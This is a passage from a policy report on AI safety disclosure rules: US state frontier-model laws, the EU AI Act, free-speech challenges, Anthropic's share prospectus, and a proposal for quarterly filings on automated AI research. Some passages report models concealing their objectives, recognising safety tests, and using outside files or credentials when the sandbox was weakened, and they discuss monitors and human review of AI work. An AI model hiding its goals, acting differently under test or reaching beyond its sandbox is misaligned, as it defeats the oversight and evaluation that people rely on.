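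The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this fine. The act gives shareholders little direct help because it does not count a fall in the value of equity as property damage.

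The legislature's findings call for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act sets no standard test, unit or form for safety results. The July 2025 version included yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow, but the final act dropped them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

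### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's SB 53, with the same thresholds, transparency report contents, false-statement ban and good-faith exception. The main difference is that New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word SB 53 does not define.

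New York also gives the state somewhat more control. Large developers must send confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The act also includes rulemaking authority, which might be broad enough for New York to standardise some reports without another statute. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

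Illinois is the other state with a comprehensive frontier safety law. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the ban on false statements takes effect in January 2027 and most other duties, including 72-hour incident reports, in January 2028. The act is distinctive in requiring a yearly audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

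WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports an objection from the industry group TechNet that private auditors would have to make highly subjective determinations. The objection has some force, because auditors have no agreed measure of safety. They can more easily judge whether a company did what its framework promised, but a developer could pass that audit more easily with a vague framework than with a strict one.

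Connecticut's law requires much less. The frontier provisions of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, protect employees who report catastrophic risks, but the act requires no public framework, incident report or test result. Since 1 October 2026, developers may not retaliate against these employees, and by January 2027 large developers must have an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach officers and directors at least quarterly. The Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 per violation. California has similar whistleblower rules, but New York does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

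These laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the California, New York and Illinois acts "essentially a national framework". It notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three acts. It also cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, up from a handful in mid-2026.

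### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers developers that place models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. These rules have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

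The act requires a developer's technical documentation to include the model's number of parameters (weights), the computing power and time used in training, and the energy consumed, which may be estimated. On request, the developer must give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. None of these numbers measures danger, although computing power is a rough guide to capability. For systemic-risk models, the documentation must also cover evaluation methods and results. The act calls for standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation protocols but does not name any, so two developers can report results from different tests.

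The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the code, but signing it is voluntary, and those that do not sign must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a systemic-risk model. The report contains the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin. This is more than any US state requires. The AI Office can use the samples to judge whether a test was hard, which it could not do from a failure rate alone. Signatories also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk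 tier they have reached.

Under the code, each company defines its own risk tiers, and its risk estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The public sees only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Signatories to the code must file a first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights is therefore reportable in Europe even if nobody is hurt, but California does not require a report in that case.

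The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the grounds include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A developer that carelessly gave an incorrect figure of 0.2% in response to such a request could be fined even if it believed the figure. This makes the EU act harsher than Rule 10b-5 on honest but careless errors, and its maximum fines are far larger than California's.

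The code gives small and medium-sized companies modest relief by letting them ask the AI Office for help and follow simplified procedures. As adopted in 2024, the act caps many fines for these companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but the cap does not cover fines on providers of general-purpose models. In any case, few companies of that size could afford to train a systemic-risk model.

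### Which duties produce a number

| Duty | Number or description | Who sees it | Can a reader compare two developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Description; numerical thresholds optional | Public | Their promises, but not their results |
| Transparency report (same states) | Description; results may be in words | Public | Only if both chose the same tests |
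| Internal-use risk summary (California, New York) | Description | State | No |
| Incident report (same three states) | Date and short description | State; aggregated figures for the public in California and New York | No |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Auditor's judgement | Public, redacted | Partly, on whether each complied |
| EU technical documentation | Size, computing power, time, energy; test results | AI Office on request | The AI Office can, mainly on size |
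| EU model report under the code | Test results and samples; risk estimates may be in words | AI Office; some public summaries | The AI Office can, in part |

California will require one published safety count, but from a different group of companies, the operators of chatbots designed for companionship. Under SB 243, signed in October 2025, they must report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online. Anyone will be able to compare operators, but the comparison will be hard to interpret, since a high count could reflect many users in distress, better detection, or a larger service. SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue, while none of the state frontier laws allows such suits over a false safety report.

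### Enforcement so far

There seems to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The closest thing was a February 2026 complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and such disputes are likely when the law mainly holds a company to its own document.

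The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It must first give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, so a fine in the first few months would have been unusually quick. New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce until 2027. California is already considering more rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

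### The free-speech objection

American companies can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. The outcome often depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual standard for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) and applies to required disclosures of purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services.

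The best-known court decision against a disclosure rule is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, issued in 2014 and reaffirmed in 2015. In 2010, Congress had told the SEC to make companies report whether their products contained minerals that might be financing armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Under the SEC's rule, a company that could not rule this out had to say in its report and on its website that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

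The court struck down that required statement by two votes to one, because it made companies accept moral responsibility for the war. In 2015 it added that *Zauderer* applied only to advertising and point-of-sale disclosures, and that the government had not shown the statement would reduce the violence. But the duties to investigate the minerals and file a report survived. On this reasoning, a duty to report that safeguards failed in 2% of attacks is easier to defend than a duty to call one's own model "dangerous".

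The leading AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the number of data points, which developers may give as a range. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on it. xAI had argued that the state was trying to influence its models' output by exposing their training data, but he found nothing in the statute to support this.

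xAI also argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that Bernal found this argument too general, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so the company could still bring better evidence.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the law advances an important governmental interest in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported in July. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws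 on drug pricing and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came on 9 November and is probably more relevant to safety figures than the xAI case. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the company that bear on investment. The court held that California probably could not constitutionally require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, which it considered too remote from the reporting company. It reached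 the same conclusion about reports on climate-related financial risk, which it said require "subjective ideological assessments".

If courts apply the same distinctions to AI, a required number could be easier to defend than a required description. The failure rate on a specified test, or the share of AI-written code that a person reviewed, is a fact about the developer's own operations. A narrative assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction, which is closer to the climate-risk report. SB 53 is easier to defend than that comparison suggests, because it mostly requires developers to summarise assessments they carry out under their own frameworks and does not prescribe a conclusion. A legal duty to estimate the probability of a catastrophe would be harder to defend, even though the estimate would be a number, and a duty to count harm done by a developer's customers might be too.

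A state could have a harder time finding evidence to defend a required safety figure. The Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable evidence that reporting a safeguard failure rate makes safeguards fail less often. A state could rely instead on its interest in informing customers and investors, which the court also accepted, but it would have to show that the figure informs them.

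The climate ruling is also preliminary, and one of the three judges, Mark Bennett, dissented from much of it. He would have blocked all the emissions reporting, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, reasoning that company-level figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. A larger panel or the Supreme Court could adopt his view. Challenges to the New York and Illinois acts would go to other appeals courts, which do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

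## Anthropic's share prospectus and safety risk without required figures

Federal securities law gives developers nearly as much freedom as the state laws do to describe their safety risks in words rather than figures. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company made public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic presents itself as safety-focused and its business is selling frontier models, so if investor disclosure alone could produce safety figures, they would probably appear in its filing.

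Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. Anthropic must now file regular reports with the SEC, and its first 10-K is due around the end of March 2027.

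Risk factors, the part of a prospectus that explains what could make the investment lose value, fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Wang and Soni of Reuters counted only the main body and found roughly 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, compared with 48 describing the business. By the same method, SpaceX's risk factors, which also covered rockets and satellites, took up about 38 of 277 pages.

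The length of a risk section is weak evidence of candour, though. Warnings help a company defend its forecasts in court, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The SEC requires a short summary when a risk section exceeds 15 pages, and Anthropic's risk section was six times that long.

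### Which safety matters carry a number

Some of the clearest numbers concern how much of Anthropic's own work AI does. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, from the amended filing of 2 November, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The figures matter for safety because people have to check far more code than before, but they also make the product look good. Neither shows how much of the code anyone reviewed or how often it was faulty.

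The most important safety disclosure was a yes-or-no finding. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed in a second amendment that it had decided it had met the threshold.

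*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two documents can be consistent because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the direction of Anthropic's research. Investors could check the decision more easily if they could track an estimated multiple, such as 1.7 times the normal pace now and 2.2 times by spring. Anthropic also warned that the data it uses to judge its pace arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

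Most other safety passages describe risks without giving figures. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its safeguards "incomplete" and wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure how well its models' aims match human intentions "may decline" because models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic also told investors that models may recognise its tests, which it called a significant limitation on assessing their safety. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that child safety risks "may be particularly acute".

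None of these quoted passages contains a measured rate, although Anthropic and its staff had published relevant figures elsewhere.

| Subject | Description in the prospectus | Figure published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | "Resource-intensive" | About 6% of research computing in one sample week in July |
| Models reaching systems they should not | A risk, with recent cybersecurity incidents as an example | Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of weakened-sandbox scenarios |
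| Misbehaviour inside the company | Could undermine research and introduce vulnerabilities | An automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 |
| Human extinction | A concern that people inside and outside the company have raised | Chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% |

Wang and Soni found that the prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The 6% figure is a partial substitute, since it covers a single week, leaves out salaries, and depends on what the company counts as safety work. Quarterly figures would be much more useful because they would show whether the share falls when competition gets tougher.

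Liability gives a company good reason to leave such numbers out. If Anthropic had copied the 3.1% from the system card into the prospectus, it would have been liable for even an honest error in that figure, whereas the word "incomplete" would be hard to prove false.

In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already materialised. This probably explains why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". But the ruling does not require a company to tell investors how often the risk has materialised.

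### How the financial figures differ

The financial parts of the filing show what a required number looks like. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) compared the company's confidential drafts with the public version and found that the table of contractual obligations stayed blank through the first draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing.

Anthropic could not have left all its financial figures blank for long, because under the SEC's accounting rules its June financial statements would generally have become too old to use on 13 November. Its 2 November amendment added third-quarter results and filled in the table, which listed about $320.0 billion of obligations. Anthropic separately put its total commitments, including those it signed after September, at $895.4 billion. It attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing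 and $2.0 billion of charges related to matching donations.

No SEC form has a line for safety failures, so a missing figure leaves no visible gap, and no SEC rule limits the age of safety test results. SEC guidance from 2020 asks companies that choose to report their own performance measures to define each one, explain how they calculate it and disclose changes in the method. The guidance would probably apply to a safety failure rate that managers presented as a measure of performance, but they can avoid it by not presenting one.

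SEC staff may have asked Anthropic to quantify some of its safety risks. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so any such letters could appear as early as mid-December 2026.

### Harm to others as a cost to the company

SEC rules require companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court told courts to decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its probability and its likely size in light of all the company's activity.

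Harm to outsiders counts under this test only to the extent that it affects the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. Anthropic also warned that another developer's accident could hurt it through public backlash and sweeping new rules.

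Suppose there is a 1% chance that criminals will use a developer's model next year in a cyberattack that costs hospitals and other businesses $20 billion, and that courts would make the developer pay $1 billion of it. The expected harm to everyone is $200 million, but the expected legal cost to the company is only $10 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), so $10 million would be roughly 0.001% of its value. Lost customers and new regulation could make the attack matter much more to investors, but a company could reasonably decide that it need not report the probability.

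The mismatch is greatest for the worst harms. Shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares, so once an accident would bankrupt the company, further damage does not add to their losses. Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that it describes a governance problem with possible consequences for society, not an ordinary technology risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating misaligned models as a routine problem. The two views are compatible, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's own staff say in public. Wang and Soni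 report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%.

### A second statement for the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not its risks to everyone else. Chakravorti therefore proposes that Anthropic also file a separate "Public Risk Statement."

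Chakravorti would decide what the statement covers partly by comparing the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in research with Oxfam. The prospectus, for example, mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability among people who let AI do their work. The statement would have to explain who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors would eventually benefit too, because productivity gains can look larger than they are when nobody counts the cost of checking.

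The proposal would need clear boundaries, since one of Chakravorti's examples, a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, had nothing to do with Anthropic. Even when a company's own model is involved, a rule would have to divide responsibility for the harm between the developer and the business that deployed the model. Lawmakers would also have to decide who could sue over a false statement. The Supreme Court has limited private claims under Rule 10b-5 to people who bought or sold the securities, so other members of the public cannot sue under that rule.

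Anthropic already has a duty that resembles this one. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law requires such companies to give shareholders a statement on their progress at least every two years, including "objective factual information" about whether they met their objectives.

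Safety figures would fit well in that statement, but the board chooses the standards, and the law requires the company to send the statement only to shareholders. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its "Company Purpose", a phrase that appears 42 times in the prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

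### What other companies file

Anthropic is an unusual company, so its prospectus cannot show how securities law works in general. In a larger study, a team at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), whose reform proposals are described below, examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings and found that about two-thirds were positive in tone. That is unsurprising, since companies use the 8-K for product launches, partnerships and earnings releases as well as for bad news. Tone is also a crude measure, because a positive filing may be accurate and the count misses incidents that companies never reported. But the result suggests that an investor who relied on 8-Ks would read much more about AI's promise than its failures.

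Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports (10-K filings) by over 7,000 companies for mentions of AI risk and read some of the passages closely. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings. Companies cited legal and competitive risks most often and paid growing attention to wider dangers such as fraud and cyberattacks. Many passages were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

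The increase shows that companies respond to a new risk even without a specific rule. Investors may still have learned little, since a standard paragraph copied from a competitor's 10-K would count as a mention. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop it, so the study is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would report test results.

### Proposals to add AI to SEC forms

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views, recommended AI disclosure rules on 4 December 2025. Companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", since many use the term loosely, and disclose how the board oversees AI, if it does. They would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their customers, where the effects were material.

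These requirements would make it easier to compare companies' claims about AI, but they would produce few safety figures. Anthropic could comply by naming a board committee and describing how it uses Claude. The recommendation is meant for all listed companies, and for most of them the main question is whether AI is changing the business.

The SSRC plan goes further, with an 8-K item for AI incidents and a standing AI section in the 10-K. The SEC introduced similar requirements for cybersecurity in 2023. Some companies used the new 8-K item for incidents they had not judged material, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to report those under a different item so that investors would not misread them. A dedicated item can therefore lead companies to disclose more than the law requires, at least when they fear that silence would look bad later.

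The effect of an AI disclosure item would depend largely on what triggers it. Anthropic sold more than $81 billion of shares about two months after disclosing the break-ins at three companies. The sale does not prove the incidents were immaterial, because investors might have paid even more without them. But if the item covered only material incidents, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a strong argument for not reporting them. An item that covered every unauthorised entry into an outside system would have included all three cases and also produced a count.

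SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected a preliminary version of the committee's recommendations because he considers the materiality rule enough. The SEC must respond publicly to the formal recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Its May 2026 proposal to let companies report twice a year would also make any figures in periodic reports less frequent.

### Whether materiality is enough

Anthropic's prospectus gives Atkins's position some support. Without an AI-specific rule, the company told investors that its safeguards had failed before, that its models might recognise tests, and that it had crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Within eight days, it also replaced "may imminently meet" with a finding that it had met the threshold. One reason may be that a company is liable under Section 11 for what its registration statement contains when the statement takes effect. A general standard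 can adapt to new dangers faster than a list of required measures, and spares thousands of retailers and banks from reporting figures designed for frontier developers.

The materiality standard is weak because the company itself first judges what is material, and courts review that judgement only if someone sues. It may also work against safety. Suppose a developer cuts two weeks of testing to release a model before a competitor. If the release wins customers and nothing goes wrong, shareholders gain from the cut, so even perfectly informed investors might reward the company for exposing other people to more danger.

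Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. That may be true of failures customers notice, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes files. It is less likely to be true of rare catastrophes, because a company could save money on safety for years before one happened.

Large funds that own shares in almost every company are a partial exception. A major accident would reduce the value of their other holdings, so they may want safety figures even when those figures don't affect the developer's own profits. But materiality usually concerns the value of the shares at issue, so a fund's losses elsewhere would not clearly count.

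Investors also have less influence over Anthropic than over most listed companies. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses four of the seven directors. Outside shareholders who disliked a safety figure could sell their shares, or sue if the figure was false, but they could not outvote the founders.

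Materiality therefore seems adequate for pricing shares but not for protecting people who don't own them. A required safety figure would need a justification other than its importance to investors. For example, Congress required companies to report conflict minerals because of a war abroad, whether or not the minerals mattered to their profits.

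## The proposal for quarterly filings on automated AI research

In its federal blueprint, ARI argues for required figures because developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research and development (R&D), and their staff may lose track of the work as it speeds up. This danger has little to do with share prices, but ARI would adapt the SEC's 10-Q and 8-K to address it. Developers would report on their automated R&D every quarter and soon after any big change.

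The filings are part of a larger plan in which a federal regulator sets minimum standards for safety frameworks and government examiners check that developers meet them. Each framework has to cover five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI R&D, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control. Automated R&D is the only area with its own filings, because it could speed up progress in all the others so much that the regulator's standards would become outdated.

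ARI also wants evidence on the disputed question of whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway acceleration or stall. Companies hold that evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of their research AI does, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

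### What a developer would file

The computing test of 10²⁶ FLOP applies as soon as training starts. A company must also have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so one that trained a single large model and then cut back would no longer be covered. Models that a company uses only internally also count, which matters because a developer can use a new model for research long before it sells access to it.

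Congress would set four broad categories of R&D activity, and the regulator would write the subcategories and measurement rules. The blueprint names only one of the four, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". In each category, a developer would report the share of its computing that went to autonomous work and how much of that work's output a person examined.

A review rate alone can mislead, so each filing would also describe how well human oversight meets a fixed test. The test covers whether people can and do step in before the AI's work goes into larger projects, and whether the volume and speed of that work leave them time to assess it. It also covers whether supervisors have the information they need and whether the review rules keep people in control of decisions.

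Between quarterly filings, a developer would have four business days to report a material shift in automation, along with any steps in its safety framework that the shift had triggered. In the blueprint's main text, the four days run from when the developer discovers the shift, but in its summary table they run from the shift itself. Those dates could be weeks apart, since a company may learn how much work its agents have taken over only when it adds up the logs. A statute would need to specify which date applies and how large a shift is material.

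Developers could include their own estimates, such as "researcher-equivalent hours", only as a supplement, because an examiner could not check them as reliably as a share of computing. Once a rule says which jobs are autonomous, an examiner can recompute their share of computing from the logs of each job. Researcher-equivalent hours depend on a guess about how long people would have taken to do the same work. If AI agents ran 10,000 small experiments that no human team would have bothered with, the developer could count the time people would have needed for all 10,000 or only for the 50 that proved useful, and an examiner could not show that either answer was wrong.

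Even with logs, developers still need systems to classify what their computing is used for, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes. The paper proposes a wider set of measures, including computing costs as a share of all AI R&D spending. Developers would only need to calculate and report that share, but it would be a cruder signal because it also changes with chip prices and researchers' pay.

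### Two invented quarters

The figures below are for an imaginary developer. The blueprint calls for the two shares and allows the estimate in the last line. A regulator might add the other lines by rule.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for AI R&D (million chip-hours) | 200 | 300 |
| Share devoted to autonomous work | 20% | 40% |
| Outputs of autonomous work, such as code changes | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
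| Share of those outputs that a person examined | 10% | 5% |
| Staff hours spent examining them | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of examined outputs that staff rejected | 2% | 1% |
| Supplement: researcher-equivalent hours, as the developer estimates them | 400,000 | 1,300,000 |

Autonomous computing tripled, from 40 million to 120 million chip-hours. Other computing also grew, from 160 million to 180 million, so AI seems to have added to the work that people direct without replacing it. Staff checked 75,000 outputs, up from 50,000, in the same number of hours, so the average check fell from 30 minutes to 20. Keeping the old review rate and 30-minute checks would have taken 75,000 hours, three times the staff time. A regulator would have good reason to ask whether people could still assess the work properly.

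The falling rejection rate is much harder to interpret. The models may have improved, or hurried reviewers may have missed more. If staff chose outputs at random and caught every fault, about 9,000 faulty outputs went unexamined in the first quarter and about 14,000 in the second, even though the rate halved. If staff focused on the riskiest outputs, those estimates are too high. An examiner could learn more by drawing a random sample from the developer's records and checking it slowly. ARI would let the regulator do this or send in an accredited private verifier.

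The regulator also could not tell whether the research was going faster, since the extra computing might have gone into failed experiments. The number of outputs could triple because agents began submitting their code in smaller pieces. The developer's own estimate of researcher-equivalent hours would add little if the developer calculated it by multiplying the number of outputs by a standard time.

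The filing also would not show whether 40% is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this problem for automation measures in general, and finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures would trigger limits. ARI does not set one either. It would have developers write thresholds for automated R&D into their frameworks, but those thresholds would be based on how models behave or score on tests. The quarterly shares are therefore most useful for deciding where examiners should look.

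### Penalties, corrections and secrecy

ARI proposes penalties for knowingly false statements and for any failure to keep the required records, though its blueprint gives no amounts. A developer could therefore be penalised for carelessly losing the logs behind its review rate, but not for carelessly misreporting the rate. That seems sensible, because an examiner can correct a wrong figure from good records but cannot check any figure without them.

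A developer that finds and corrects its own mistake in good faith is protected from a penalty for the original filing. For example, if the imaginary developer learned that its system had counted automatic approvals as human checks, and that the true review rate was 3%, not 5%, it could safely tell the regulator. Under securities law, the same correction could cause the share price to fall and lead to a class action.

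Truthful disclosure "alone" would never lead to a penalty, but the regulator could act on a broken promise that it revealed, such as reviewing 5% of autonomous work when the developer's framework promised 10%. The regulator could also respond to a truthful filing by imposing stricter reporting. Filing would give the developer no immunity, so people harmed by its models could still sue under state law, and a court would not have to presume that a company with good filings had behaved well.

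The filings would be confidential, and trade secrets would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get an annual report combining the developers' figures, and summaries of the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to outsiders. With so few companies, the combined figures may reveal confidential information. If only three developers filed, each could subtract its own computing from the published total and learn the sum of the other two.

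ARI would follow the SEC's quarterly schedule but adopt very little of its liability. A 10-Q is public, executives certify it, and investors who lose money can sue over it. Only the government would see the full ARI filing or be able to punish a false one. ARI also changes the meaning of "material", so a developer would have to report a sudden doubling of autonomous research even if it made no difference to the company's value. This avoids the main weakness of relying on investors' interests.

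The drawback is that outsiders cannot use most of the information. Strauss and colleagues, who favour disclosure through the SEC, argue that standardised AI disclosures can build trust and speed up adoption, much as financial standards helped securities markets grow. But a filing that customers never see cannot increase their trust in a developer.

### Anthropic's figures as a test of the design

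Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measures of automated research. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading developers made separate disclosures in the same week of September. According to *Comprehension Audits*, both companies report how productive their contributors are, and OpenAI also reports how fast it runs experiments and how often its coding agents succeed or need help, grouped by estimated task length.

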